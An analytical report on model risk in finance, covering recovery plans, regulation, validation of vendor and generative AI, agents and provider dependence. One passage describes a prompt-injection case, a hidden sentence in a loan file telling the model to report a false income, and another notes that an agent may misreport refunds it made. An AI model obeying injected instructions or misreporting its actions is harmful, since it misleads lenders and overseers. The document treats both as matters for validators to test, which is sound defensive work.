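Engineers should diagnose the failure on a copy of the system. They can replay saved inputs from before and after the failure and look for the first pipeline stage where the values differ. If the values match at every stage, the cause is probably the model itself or a change in real-world conditions, and the developers have to take over.

The repair should match the cause. If a broken data join caused the failure, engineers fix the join and leave the model unchanged. If the model still ranks clients well but its probabilities are too low, developers may only need to recalibrate it, which means adjusting its parameters to recent data. Sudjianto and Zhang reserve retraining from scratch for cases in which recalibration isn't enough, typically after large drift in a model that has been in use for a long time.

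The more a repair changes, the more revalidation it needs. After engineers fix a data feed, validators can replay a week of corrected inputs and confirm that the predictions are normal again. A recalibrated model needs new tests of its probabilities, and a retrained model needs nearly all the tests the original did, including robustness tests. Sudjianto and Zhang's list of revalidation steps covers assumptions, back-tests and stress tests, but it also includes retraining and recalibration. Including those two seems unwise, because validators who retrain a model end up checking their own work.

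Validators also can't wait to see who defaults, since the lender wants its model back within days. They have to rely on older data with known outcomes and on whether the inputs and scores look right, so the model should return gradually. It can first score applications while the lender still uses the scorecard to make decisions, and staff can investigate cases where the two disagree. The lender might then use the model for a tenth of its usual decisions, then half, and keep the scorecard ready throughout.

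Before the restart, someone has to remove the temporary fixes. If developers retrain the model to predict the new default rate of 29.5% but leave in place the overlay that multiplies its predictions by 1.44, the average prediction becomes about 42%.

### The rules on continuity

In Britain, the PRA and the FCA require firms to set an impact tolerance, their term for a tolerance for disruption, for each important business service. Shelby explains that since a transition period ended in 2025, firms have had to show that they can stay within these tolerances.

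A tolerance for disruption has to account for how long customers wait. If the hypothetical lender counted only the time its model was down, it would report a two-day disruption, even though the last customer in the queue would wait more than a month.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. It covers technology risk management, incident reporting, resilience testing and oversight of technology suppliers, and it requires firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year. Shelby reads the law as covering any AI system that supports a financial service. On that reading, an EU bank can't leave its card model out of its recovery plans just because validators already oversee it.

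Makers of medical devices may need permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they release a significant change to a device's software. A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get this permission in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release a change that follows it without applying again.

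Suppose a program that detects pneumonia in X-rays begins to miss cases at hospitals with a new type of scanner. If the plan covers retraining on images from new scanners, the maker can retrain the program, run the agreed tests and release the new version. If the repair requires a change the plan doesn't cover, such as adding blood-test results as an input, the maker may have to apply to the FDA again. The plan speeds up repair and revalidation but doesn't provide a fallback, so hospitals still need a radiologist to read the X-rays until the repaired version is released.

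Trading desks have the most automatic fallback. Under the Basel Committee's market-risk rules, a bank may use its own model to calculate a desk's capital only while the model passes back-testing and profit-and-loss attribution, which compares the gains and losses that the risk model can explain with those from the desk's pricing systems. If a model fails, the desk has to go back to the standardised approach, a formula set by regulators that requires substantially more capital, according to Peysakhovich and Sieradzki. (They are a less reliable guide to who writes the rules, since they credit SR 11-7, an American text, to the Basel Committee.)

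Because regulators have chosen the trigger and the fallback in advance, a bank can't give a failing model another few months. The higher capital requirement also gives the bank a reason to repair the model. But the formula replaces only the capital figure, so the desk still needs some way to measure its risks every day. A card lender could likewise decide in advance that, if its model fails a stated test, it will cut all new credit limits by a fifth until validators approve a repair.

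### Whether validators and resilience teams work apart

According to Shelby, a firm might validate a model carefully and still have no fallback because its model-risk and operational-resilience functions "rarely share a register". As a result, the firm may check a model for accuracy and fairness but never list it among the things its card service depends on.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Shelby cites no source for the claim about registers and presents no survey, interviews or incidents of his own. His three worked examples are invented. He cites a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about three-quarters of firms were using AI in 2024, but the survey doesn't show who keeps track of it. Much of the official concern he describes is about dependence on a few AI suppliers, which can be a problem even in a firm whose teams work closely together.

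A bank can test the claim on its own models in an afternoon by comparing the validators' list of high-materiality models with the resilience team's map of important services and counting the models that appear in only one of them.

Shelby also argues that impact tolerances miss the most typical AI failure, in which a model keeps answering on time but its answers get worse. A service that fails this way never breaches a tolerance that sets only a maximum number of hours. The argument overstates the gap in the rules, since Shelby's own definition of a tolerance includes the extent of a disruption as well as its duration. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page also describes a 2022 exercise about corrupted data in a retail payments scheme, so British authorities had already considered failures other than outages. Still, hours are easier to measure than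 wrong answers, and many firms may have set their tolerances only in hours.

His remedy is worth adopting even if he is wrong about how firms organise themselves. Firms would set a second limit for correctness and decide beforehand how bad a model's answers must be before they treat it as failed. Since a lender learns about defaults too late, it could send a fixed set of test applications through the live system every hour and compare the scores with the expected ones. This would reveal altered code or an unannounced change to the model, but not concept drift, because the test applications and their expected scores stay the same. Shelby accepts that such monitoring is harder for a model that a supplier runs and can change without notice.

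He also sorts AI systems into four tiers by how critical they are and how easily a firm could do without them, which helps the firm decide where to rehearse first. His table has no tier for systems of low importance that staff could replace with manual work, and there must be many of these.

### Rehearsing the plan

A rehearsal can take several forms. In a discussion exercise, the people in charge talk through a failure and find out whether they know who has the authority to switch the model off. In a parallel run, the fallback scores real applications while the model still makes the decisions, so validators can compare the results without affecting customers. Only a live switch, in which the fallback takes over for an hour or a day, shows whether staff and systems can handle the volume.

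Live rehearsals can themselves cause losses. In October 2011, nine months before its large loss, Knight used test data in a weekend recovery exercise. One of its trading desks was still using that data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist, but the SEC criticised it for fixing only that problem and not asking whether other systems could also send faulty orders. A rehearsal therefore needs to end with someone confirming that the normal model, data and settings are back.

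Regulators can organise exercises across many firms at once. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms could prepare for market shocks caused by automated systems (Insurance Journal, *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say*, 2026). The committee acknowledged that the regulators already ran extensive cyber and resilience exercises, but said that none was specific to AI (QA Financial, *Standard Chartered legal head flags urgent push for AI stress testing*). Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told MPs that an AI-specific market stress test would be valuable (Claims Journal, 2026).

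The FCA first responded that rigid AI-specific rules might not keep pace with the technology, according to The Paypers' *FCA and Bank of England urged to adopt AI stress tests*. That doesn't really answer the committee's call for stress tests, because a stress test isn't a rule and regulators can write a new scenario every year.

The Bank of England's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), was more detailed. Breeden, its deputy governor, rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach but agreed that stress tests were useful. She wrote that the Bank was adding AI scenarios to its cyber and operational testing, studying how AI might affect the economy, and simulating whether AI trading agents would all buy or sell at the same time. This work could inform a market stress test, but it isn't yet the test the committee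 asked for.

The Bank has made more progress with operational exercises. In April it launched a test of how firms would cope if a cloud provider or another supplier failed, which is due to report in summer 2027. An industry group then simulated a cloud failure in October, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities planned a December rehearsal of their own response to several simultaneous AI-related incidents, and the Bank's 2027 test will include a scenario about the most advanced AI models. These plans appeared as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI was making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

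Breeden has also urged banks to prepare "bare metal" recovery, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns banks to prepare for AI-enabled cyber breaches* (2026). This means keeping separate systems that can run core services if attackers disable the main ones. Banks would probably restore payments and accounts first, so a lender should expect its credit model to be restored later. It should also find out whether its scorecard could run on the separate system.

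These exercises mostly concern attacks and failed suppliers, and the Bank's stress tests are voluntary and open only to firms important to the whole financial system. None of the announced scenarios covers a lender whose own model has been approving the wrong people for a week. A lender that wants to test whether it can decide 7,000 applications a day with its scorecard will have to run its own exercise.

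## Validating vendor models and generative AI

A lender that built its own card model can read the code, retrain the model and choose when to change it. If a vendor owns the model, the lender's validators may see only its inputs and outputs and have to treat it as a black box.

Validators who don't have the vendor's code can't run attacks that need a gradient or check how the vendor fills gaps in the data. They also need the training data to tell whether the model was trained on their test cases. If the vendor trained a credit score on loans from 2024, a back-test on 2024 loans will overstate its accuracy. Large language models, which generate text, are trained on much of the public internet, so their training data may include any published test. Validators can avoid this problem by testing on the lender's own unpublished cases from after the vendor finished training.

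The lender also loses control over updates. A vendor can change a model the day after validators approve it, sometimes without telling its customers.

Testing a model from outside can still work well when the tester can find out what actually happened. Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than in Epic's own tests, and researchers could show this with only the model's scores and the patients' records because they could find out who had developed sepsis. A lender can test a bought credit score the same way once borrowers have repaid or defaulted, but a letter written by a language model has no later outcome to compare it with.

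### The Reserve Bank of India's substitutes

On 3 December 2026, India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), issued final guidance on model risk for banks, other lenders and credit bureaus. According to Business Standard, firms that can't see a vendor model's design or training data may test its outputs against predefined benchmarks, back-test it, and assess whether its outputs are stable and robust. The table applies these methods to a credit score bought from a vendor.

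| Substitute | What a lender could do | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | Score 5,000 past applicants and compare the AUC with an agreed minimum | Whether the vendor trained on similar or identical cases |
| Back-test | Compare predicted and actual defaults | Whether the next version will do as well |
| Output stability | Submit the same applicants every week and compare the scores | Why a score moved |
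| Robustness | Change incomes by 2% and count the changed decisions | Whether an untested change would do more harm |

In its stricter June consultation draft, *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), the RBI told firms to validate vendor models themselves, even if the vendor offered a certificate. Contracts had to provide audit rights, enough technical documentation for validation, and arrangements for continuity and exit. EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026) reports that firms should still arrange their own validation.

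The contract terms are now more flexible. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that firms may adjust them when information about a model is unavailable, and may use a model before validating it in exceptional circumstances. A firm that can't get enough information must identify and limit the resulting risks, and it "remains accountable for its outcomes". This is realistic, since a small lender can't make a large AI company reveal its training data. But the lender loses some bargaining power, because vendors that wanted Indian customers would have had more reason to supply documents if every contract had to require them.

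The RBI sets no deadline or uniform standard for validation. News reports disagree about who approves high-risk models. Business Standard says a senior management committee does, while EconoTimes says the board's risk committee does, as in the June draft. Business Standard is probably right, because EconoTimes also describes a board-approved "framework", which Mint says the RBI replaced with a policy.

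Business Standard reports that the final guidance adds human oversight, output checks, and measures to address limited explainability and varying answers for systems that generate content or take actions. According to Mint, staff must also be able to override a system or shut it down, and firms must guard against employees trusting it blindly.

In its more detailed June draft, RBI asked for tests with abnormal and hostile inputs, including red-teaming, in which people try to make a system misbehave. It also asked that customers have the option of switching to a human. It said similar inputs should not produce "excessive or unexplained variation", but gave no figure for what counts as excessive.

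### When the same question gets different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt (the text given to the model), whereas a credit scorecard always gives the same applicant the same score. The model builds its answer from short pieces of text, selecting each one at random from a weighted list of candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it selects an unlikely one. Validators therefore have to measure how much the output varies when the input stays the same before they can tell what effect a changed input has.

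The basic method is repeated sampling. A validator submits one prompt many times, each time in a fresh session, and counts the failures. Suppose a bank's assistant must never tell a customer that a loan is certain to be approved, and 100 runs produce no such promise. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 100 clean runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a model makes no false promises in 100 test conversations, the validator can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3%. At 10,000 such conversations a day, that could mean almost 300 false promises. When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of conversations tested, so the validator needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

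Running one prompt 3,000 times reveals little about how a model responds to other prompts. The model may give a careful answer to "Will I get the loan?" but not to "So I'm basically approved, right?" Validators therefore reword each prompt without changing its meaning and sample responses to every version. Spreading 3,000 runs over 300 realistic questions is usually better than using them all on one, though ten runs per question are too few to measure any single question's failure rate well.

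When a system reads documents, validators also test it by changing those documents. Suppose a language model reads a loan file and reports the applicant's monthly income. Adding an insurance brochure to the file shouldn't change the answer, but if validators remove the payslip, the model should report that the income is missing. If a bad scan turns €3,800 into €8,800, the model can't recover the true figure from that page alone, but it should detect the mismatch with the bank statement. Validators have to decide the right response to each change before they run the test.

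A dishonest applicant could also hide a sentence in the file telling the model to report an income of €9,000. This is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions in text it should only read. Random corruption would almost never produce such a sentence, so validators have to write tests for it.

### Describing the answers as a distribution

*A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) uses repeated sampling to compare prompts, models and dates. Garcia-Lorite works at the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino at the insurer VidaCaixa. They fix the model, prompt and settings, run the prompt N times, group answers that mean the same thing, and calculate each group's share of the total. Then they change the prompt and repeat.

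To compare the two sets of shares, p and q, they use the total variation distance:

D = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If a prompt produces 95% "medium risk" answers and 5% "high risk" answers, and rewording it changes the shares to 85% and 15%, the distance is 0.10. The distance ranges from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the two prompts have no answers in common.

In their first experiment, Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to classify the risk of a borrower who earns €60,000 a year, pays €24,000 a year on debts and has missed no payments. The prompt includes the classification rules, under which debt payments of between 30% and 50% of income mean medium risk. This borrower's payments are 40% of income, so the correct answer is medium risk. The researchers tested five wordings of the question at temperatures of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.0, with 100 runs each.

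The model sometimes called the borrower high risk, and how often it did so depended strongly on the wording of the prompt. Asking it to review the ratio before answering didn't reliably help, and some rewordings made it less accurate. One likely reason is that several prompts allowed the model to write only the category, so it couldn't write out the calculation first. No bank should need a language model for this task, since a line of ordinary code would get it right every time, but errors on such a simple task raise more concern about using the model for harder ones.

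In the second experiment, the model was asked for the best music album ever, 50 times at each temperature. When it could write a list, it usually put *Sgt. Pepper's Lonely Hearts Club Band* first and *The Dark Side of the Moon* third or fourth. When it had to name a single album, it named *The Dark Side of the Moon* in most runs and never named *Sgt. Pepper*. Because an instruction about format changed the answer, a bank that tests an assistant's full explanations and then launches a version that replies in one line could find that its answers change too.

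Garcia-Lorite and Merino then added a sentence about the user. The table shows how often the model named *The Dark Side of the Moon*. The figures for the user who dislikes Pink Floyd, the band that made the album, are inferred from the published distances.

| Added to the prompt | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 1.3 | Temperature 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 88% | 82% |
| User is male | 92% | 92% | 84% |
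| User is female | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| User is American | 36% | 52% | 42% |
| User dislikes Pink Floyd | 18% | 18% | 24% |
| User dislikes the album | 0% | 4% | 4% |

The last two rows test a control, an instruction meant to prevent an unwanted answer. When told that the user disliked Pink Floyd, the model still recommended a Pink Floyd album about a fifth of the time. Naming the album reduced the rate to 0%, but in only 50 runs, so the true rate could be as high as 6%. A bank that instructs its assistant not to discuss "investment advice" should likewise test whether the instruction stops it from recommending a particular fund.

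The difference between men and women needs more careful interpretation. Garcia-Lorite and Merino count the leading answer's share as changed if it moves by more than 0.06, or three answers in 50. They use this threshold only to describe results, and it would raise too many false alarms if used for monitoring. For an answer that appears 90% of the time, two batches of 50 from an unchanged model would differ by more than the threshold in about a quarter of comparisons. Pooling the runs across temperatures gives stronger evidence. The model named the album in 130 of 150 runs with nothing added and in 147 of 150 for a female user, a gap that chance would rarely produce. This gap is harmless for music, but the same gap in advice about credit limits would need an explanation.

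They also calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is more sensitive to answers that had not appeared before. At a temperature of 1.3, telling the model that the user was American moved the shares further than telling it the user was Nigerian (a distance of 0.36 against 0.24). But the divergence was larger for the Nigerian user (0.183 against 0.120) because more of the answers were new, including an album by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. A bank may want this sensitivity, since an invented fee is usually worse than a shift between two acceptable answers.

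The experiments cover one small model and two tasks, and many developers would choose a temperature below 0.8 for classification. Garcia-Lorite and Merino don't claim that the results apply to other models. Their method needs only the model's answers, so a bank can use it on a vendor's model. Its drawback is the number of runs, which grows with every added prompt and condition.

### Who scores the answers

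A validator can count wrong risk categories automatically, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph is correct. In one borrower test, the prompt asked for the category first and then the explanation. Some answers began with "High risk", showed the ratio calculation, and ended with a correction to "Medium risk". Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that a scorer who read the whole answer would mark every response to that prompt correct. If the bank's software read only the first line, some borrowers would still get the wrong category. The scoring method should therefore match how the bank will use the answer.

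Human reviewers can judge meaning but are slow and may disagree about the same answer. A second language model can score thousands of answers in an hour but also makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the scoring model catches 18 of them but also flags 29 of the 980 correct ones. The measured failure rate would be 4.7%, more than twice the true 2%, and most of the flagged answers would be correct.

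When validators use one model to score another's answers, they can correct for the scoring model's errors if they know how often it errs. To find out, they have people check all the answers it flagged and a random sample of the rest, because the unflagged answers contain the failures it missed. A scoring model from the same vendor may share the tested model's mistakes. If both misread a debt ratio in the same way, their agreement isn't evidence that the answer is right.

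### When the system takes actions

If a language model drafts a letter with the wrong interest rate, an employee can correct the letter before sending it. An AI agent might send the letter, change the rate in the customer's account and make a payment. Staff can change the rate back, but they may not recover the money.

An agent's errors also add up over a task. If each of 20 steps independently has a 0.5% chance of going wrong, about 9.5% of tasks will contain at least one error. Testing the steps separately would make the agent look much safer than it is.

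In its November framework for examiners, the OCC suggests judging generative and agentic AI systems more by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given them and how closely people oversee them than by their technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Examiners may also consider whether an action can be reversed, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

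Two Federal Reserve economists go further. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the formula that banks use for expected credit losses:

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is how much the action can affect. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of wrongly making a €5,000 payment, and the bank fails to recover 60% of such money. The expected loss is €3 per payment. Capping payments at €500 cuts it to €0.30 without improving the model.

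Nagaraj and Lee also argue that irreversible harm calls for prevention rather than later detection, which comes too late. Their proof assumes that review cannot intercept the action in time. That is true of an instant payment to a fraudster who empties the account at once, but a bank that holds new payments for an hour gives reviewers a chance to stop them. The paper is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but banks can use its argument to check, for each action, whether a delay, a cap or a second approval would make the harm reversible.

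Validators have to test an AI agent's actions as well as its words. They can give it a copy of the bank's systems with invented customers, then compare the accounts before and after each task, because an agent may report that it has refunded €50 when it has refunded €500 or nothing at all. Timeouts need particular attention, because an agent that gets no reply to a payment request may send the payment again. Validators should also press the stop button halfway through a task and check what remains unfinished.

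Requiring a person to approve each action helps only if that person can judge the action. Steptoe notes that the OCC's framework includes checking whether staff have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An employee who must approve 400 payments an hour has nine seconds for each and will probably approve nearly all of them.

### Depending on the provider

Most banks that use a large language model send their prompts to a provider's servers, so an outage there stops every service that relies on the model. The provider's updates may also change a bought AI model's behaviour or capabilities, a risk listed in the June draft of the RBI's guidance. The draft asked firms to cover loss of a model and declining performance in their continuity plans, with a fallback for each.

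A bank can detect an unannounced update by rerunning its original validation prompts every week and comparing the distribution of answers with the original one. It needs enough runs to distinguish a real change from chance. If a prompt failed twice in 100 runs at validation and fails six times in 100 now, the model may have changed, but an unchanged model with a steady failure rate of 4% would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. The same rates over 500 runs each, or 10 failures and then 30, would be hard to explain by chance. Banks can also ask the provider to keep them on a fixed version and announce changes in advance, so that validators can test a new version before customers use it.

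Staying on a fixed version only postpones the problem, because providers eventually retire old models. If the provider gives six months' notice, the bank can validate a replacement in time. If the provider withdraws the model suddenly, for example after a security problem or a government order, the bank faces the equivalent of an outage with no end date. The provider may offer its next model as a replacement, but the bank's validators won't have tested it.

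### Whether a second provider is a real fallback

A contract with a second provider protects a bank only if the second model can do the job. A prompt that works well on one model may fail on another, because developers usually adjust the wording until the first model gives good answers. The second model may also put the category in a different place, so the bank's software misreads it, or refuse requests that the first one accepted. Since Garcia-Lorite and Merino's results apply only to one model, prompt and configuration, the bank needs to test the fallback separately. With 300 questions and ten runs each, the bank would have another 3,000 answers to score every time either provider changes its model.

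The bank can reuse its test questions, correct answers and scoring rules with a second provider's model because they describe what the bank needs, even when its prompts don't transfer. It can keep a separate prompt for each model and send the second provider a small share of real traffic, which also shows whether the connection works.

The two providers may also fail together. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages were independent, both would be down together for about 13 minutes a year. If one outage in five has a shared cause, such as a cloud company that both use, the time they are down together rises to almost nine hours. When only one provider fails, its customers will turn to the other at the same moment, and that provider may not have capacity for them.

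Two vendors may sell products built on the same underlying model. Nagaraj and Lee argue that adding agents doesn't diversify away the risk of a fault in a model they share. A bank can reduce its exposure by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, since nobody can update or withdraw that copy without the bank's knowledge, but it then has to maintain the model itself. For a customer-service assistant, a page of fixed answers and enough trained staff may be a better fallback than another language model, because they don't fail for the same reasons the assistant does.

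### Should model-risk rules cover these systems?

American regulators left generative and agentic AI out of SR 26-2, while the RBI covers them in the same guidance as other models and adds safeguards. Garcia-Lorite and Merino's argument supports the RBI's approach. They consider language models more complex than earlier models but think validators face the same questions about normal behaviour, sensitivity to inputs and performance under stress. When a bank adds a language model to its model inventory, it also assigns someone independent to test it.

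The argument against using the old validation methods is that they fit generative AI badly. Validators can't list every sentence a customer might type, and an approval may go out of date when the provider changes the model. With agents, the main danger may be what they are permitted to do rather than how accurate a model is. For example, the OCC's simple payment agent falls outside the definition of a model in both SR 26-2 and the final Indian guidance if it follows only fixed rules. According to Mint, the RBI still asks for appropriate governance of such tools when they are material to the business.

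The OCC tells examiners to supplement existing practice on model risk, technology and compliance, and not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. This division of work seems right, since validators know how to measure error rates and technology staff know how to restrict access. But it could leave a gap if each group assumes the other has tested an AI agent as a whole. A bank can close the gap by naming one person to approve the agent's launch after reviewing both its failure rates and the list of actions it can take.

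## Why robustness tests and recovery plans are skipped

No regulator appears to have published the share of models that firms deploy without a robustness test or a working fallback. Surveys mostly cover firms' policies, committees and monitoring, and a firm can have all of these without testing a model on perturbed inputs. The published figures therefore show where checking is limited, but not how often firms omit a particular test.

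### What firms report about themselves

The latest official survey in Britain, the Bank of England and FCA's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), received replies from 196 firms. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey, and that the results don't describe the whole sector. Firms that have governance work to report may also be more willing to answer detailed questions about it.

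Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of these firms have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% have a central governance or model-risk forum. But the law firm concludes that controls are stronger before deployment than after it, because many firms reported human approval and review before launch, and far fewer reported ongoing monitoring and periodic review.

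Legal 500 describes that result more narrowly, as a finding about controls on data risk. This reading is probably right, since one of the less common controls was testing for data leakage. If so, the survey provides little evidence about whether firms test their models on noisy or missing inputs.

Firms rated many of their cloud suppliers as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested their exit plans. An exit plan covers moving to another supplier, which can take months, so even a firm that has tested its plan may have no fallback if a model fails suddenly.

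IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) reports on a survey by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries. SAS sells risk and compliance software, so it benefits if banks feel unprepared. Some of the headline figures also don't measure whether banks skip robustness tests or recovery plans.

| Finding | Share of banks | How far it shows a gap |
|---|---|---|
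| No defined "kill switch" for a model that crosses set limits | 42% | A real gap in recovery, though some of these banks may be able to stop a model without a written procedure |
| Real-time monitoring of model drift | 19% | Overstates the gap, because a card model with monthly inputs doesn't need checking every second |
| Continuous retraining or updating | 36% | Not clearly a gap, since automatic retraining can teach a model the faults in a broken data feed |
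| No dedicated policy on AI model risk | 26% | Possibly small, because a general model-risk policy may cover AI |
| At least one large language model outside formal governance | 92% | Shows that bypassing the process is common, but one experiment is enough to count |

### What supervisors have found

In 2025, the PRA reviewed how firms govern AI and machine-learning models. That October, it discussed the subject with 21 firms, though it doesn't say whether these were the firms it had reviewed (PRA, 2025). The slides from those meetings, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), contain the most direct official statement on robustness testing. According to the slides, firms frequently test models on clean, well-curated data and then use them in "noisy, adversarial, or dynamic environments", which makes the test results too optimistic.

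The PRA also found that firms' policies let the frequency of monitoring depend on a model's risk tier but generally set no quantitative limits. Some firms' inventories contradicted their policies; for example, a policy might rate every machine-learning model as at least medium complexity while the inventory listed such models as low complexity. An error like this can remove a test without anyone deciding to skip it, because low-tier models get lighter checks.

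The slides give no counts, so "frequently" could mean a third of models or nearly all of them. Other accounts are consistent with the slides. In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman (2025) brought together heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies, who agreed that early AI experiments had exposed structural gaps in monitoring and validation. They were still discussing how to reach full compliance with SS1/23 almost 17 months after it took effect. In its letter on priorities for 2026, the PRA told deposit-takers to make fixing any shortcomings in model risk management a priority.

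A year later, the FCA published examples from its supervision and its AI Lab in *AI in financial services* (2026). Some firms had launched AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so nobody had a clear way to raise risks when they emerged. Others had no formal process to test, challenge and approve a use of AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that the FCA listed launching automated customer journeys without sufficient testing as poor practice. The regulator chose which examples to publish, so they can't show how many firms behave this way.

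In trading, RTS 6 legally requires testing and annual validation. The FCA's 2025 multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls still found weaknesses in some firms' testing and documentation.

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar et al., 2020) reported that 25 of 28 organisations lacked the right tools to secure their models. People cited this figure for years, but it is now out of date because free tools have become easy to find. The sample was also small, and the study covered attacks, not noise or recovery.

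A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2023), covered 139 practitioners. The number of defences an organisation had depended on whether it had encountered threats or expected to become a target. This suggests that perceived need matters as well as tools. A lender that records successful fraud as ordinary default will see few attacks and have little reason to test for them.

The evidence suggests that robustness testing and recovery planning are weaker than the rest of model governance in many firms, and supervisors in Britain keep finding the same weaknesses.

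### Rewards for accuracy and an early launch

The most common explanation is that firms reward developers and business units for a high average score and a launch on schedule. Suppose a new card model should earn the lending division €50,000 a week more than the old one, and full robustness testing would delay its launch by three weeks, at a cost of €150,000. If there is a 5% chance that the tests reveal a fault which would otherwise cost €5 million, they save €250,000 on average, so the bank should run them.

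The division's manager may see it differently, because losses from a bad credit model take a year or two to appear. If there is an even chance that the manager will have changed jobs by then, only €125,000 of the expected saving affects them. That is less than the cost of the delay, so even an honest manager could skip the test.

The evidence for this mechanism comes mostly from interviews. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021) is based on interviews with 53 practitioners in high-stakes fields. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes worse problems later. The study also found that organisations valued building models more highly than looking after data. Robustness testing resembles data work in this respect, since success means that nothing goes wrong. But the study didn't compare teams with different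 incentives or ask specifically about robustness tests.

In a survey reported by IT-Online, 63% of banking leaders said they would use a model they couldn't explain if it performed better than one they could. The survey question was about explainability rather than stability, but the answers show how easily performance can outrank other qualities. The FCA's examples of tools launched before governance was in place also fit the theory that firms put performance first, though a simpler explanation could also be that some firms didn't know what governance the tools needed.

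### Failures that appear too late to teach anyone

A developer who skips a test usually sees no consequences for months, because defaults take that long to appear, and each month without problems makes the test seem unnecessary. A team that launches a credit card model in January may not learn its true accuracy until the following spring, after launching three more models without the test.

In *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of 18 machine-learning engineers, participants described adding failures they had seen in live use to the data on which they test the next version. This is sensible, but it fills the test set with problems that appear quickly. A fault that takes a year to appear is added a year late, and only if someone still connects it with the model.

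Slow feedback can't be the whole explanation. Hospitals find out within days which patients have sepsis, yet many were using Epic's original sepsis model before researchers in Michigan published a test that it failed badly. Someone still has to compare the predictions with the outcomes, and under the hospitals' contracts and budgets, that may have been nobody's job. Trading firms, which can lose money within seconds, have kill switches and annual stress tests, but the law requires both, so we can't conclude that fast feedback alone would have led firms to adopt them.

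### Tests that no model can fail

Stability measures such as the ArPPV have no accepted limit, so a validator can't easily use a high figure to stop a launch. When time is short, people drop tests that can't change the decision.

The PRA's finding that monitoring policies mostly lack quantitative limits is the best evidence that this happens in practice. The PRA also doubts that a check every six months is enough for models that recalibrate themselves. A model that recalibrates weekly goes through 26 versions between checks. If each version approves 0.2 percentage points more applicants than the last, no single change looks material, but the approval rate will have risen by about five percentage points by the next check.

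Firms seem less likely to skip tests that have a numerical requirement. Trading firms must test their systems at twice their recent peak volume, and a trading desk whose capital model fails back-testing must switch to the standard formula. Regulators set both the number and the consequence of failing in each case, so it is hard to say which of the two keeps firms running the test.

A fixed number also encourages people to meet it in the easiest way. If a bank limited volatility without specifying the type of noise, developers could get more models to pass by switching from raw to adaptive noise.

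### Too few validators, who arrive too late

A hypothetical bank has six validators, who each complete eight validations a year and spend six and a half weeks on each one, so the team can handle 48 models a year. If the bank starts building 60 a year, each validation has to take 5.2 weeks, which is over six working days less. Validators can't drop the review of the model's design or the comparison with actual outcomes, because committees look for those, so they will probably cut time from robustness tests and fallback checks.

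Late testing makes the shortage worse. A developer who learns in the first month that the model is unstable near one payment variable can constrain the model in an afternoon. If the validator finds the same instability a week before launch, fixing it requires retraining and new tests, which delay the launch. The team is then more likely to note the problem in the report and promise to fix it in the next version.

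The evidence on staffing is indirect. In the previous Bank of England and FCA survey, the largest constraints on using AI, apart from regulation, were the safety, security and robustness of models, followed by a shortage of skills (Lewis Silkin, 2024). The Bank of England (2026) later held three roundtables with banks and insurers. According to QA Financial, firms said their risk functions remained cautious about AI, suggesting that current model-risk methods may not be sustainable as these systems spread.

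That complaint deserves somewhat less weight because the Bank had invited the firms to discuss what held back their use of AI. A developer who waits four months for approval will call the process unsustainable whether the validators are understaffed or are finding real faults. Neither source reports the number of validators or how long models wait for approval.

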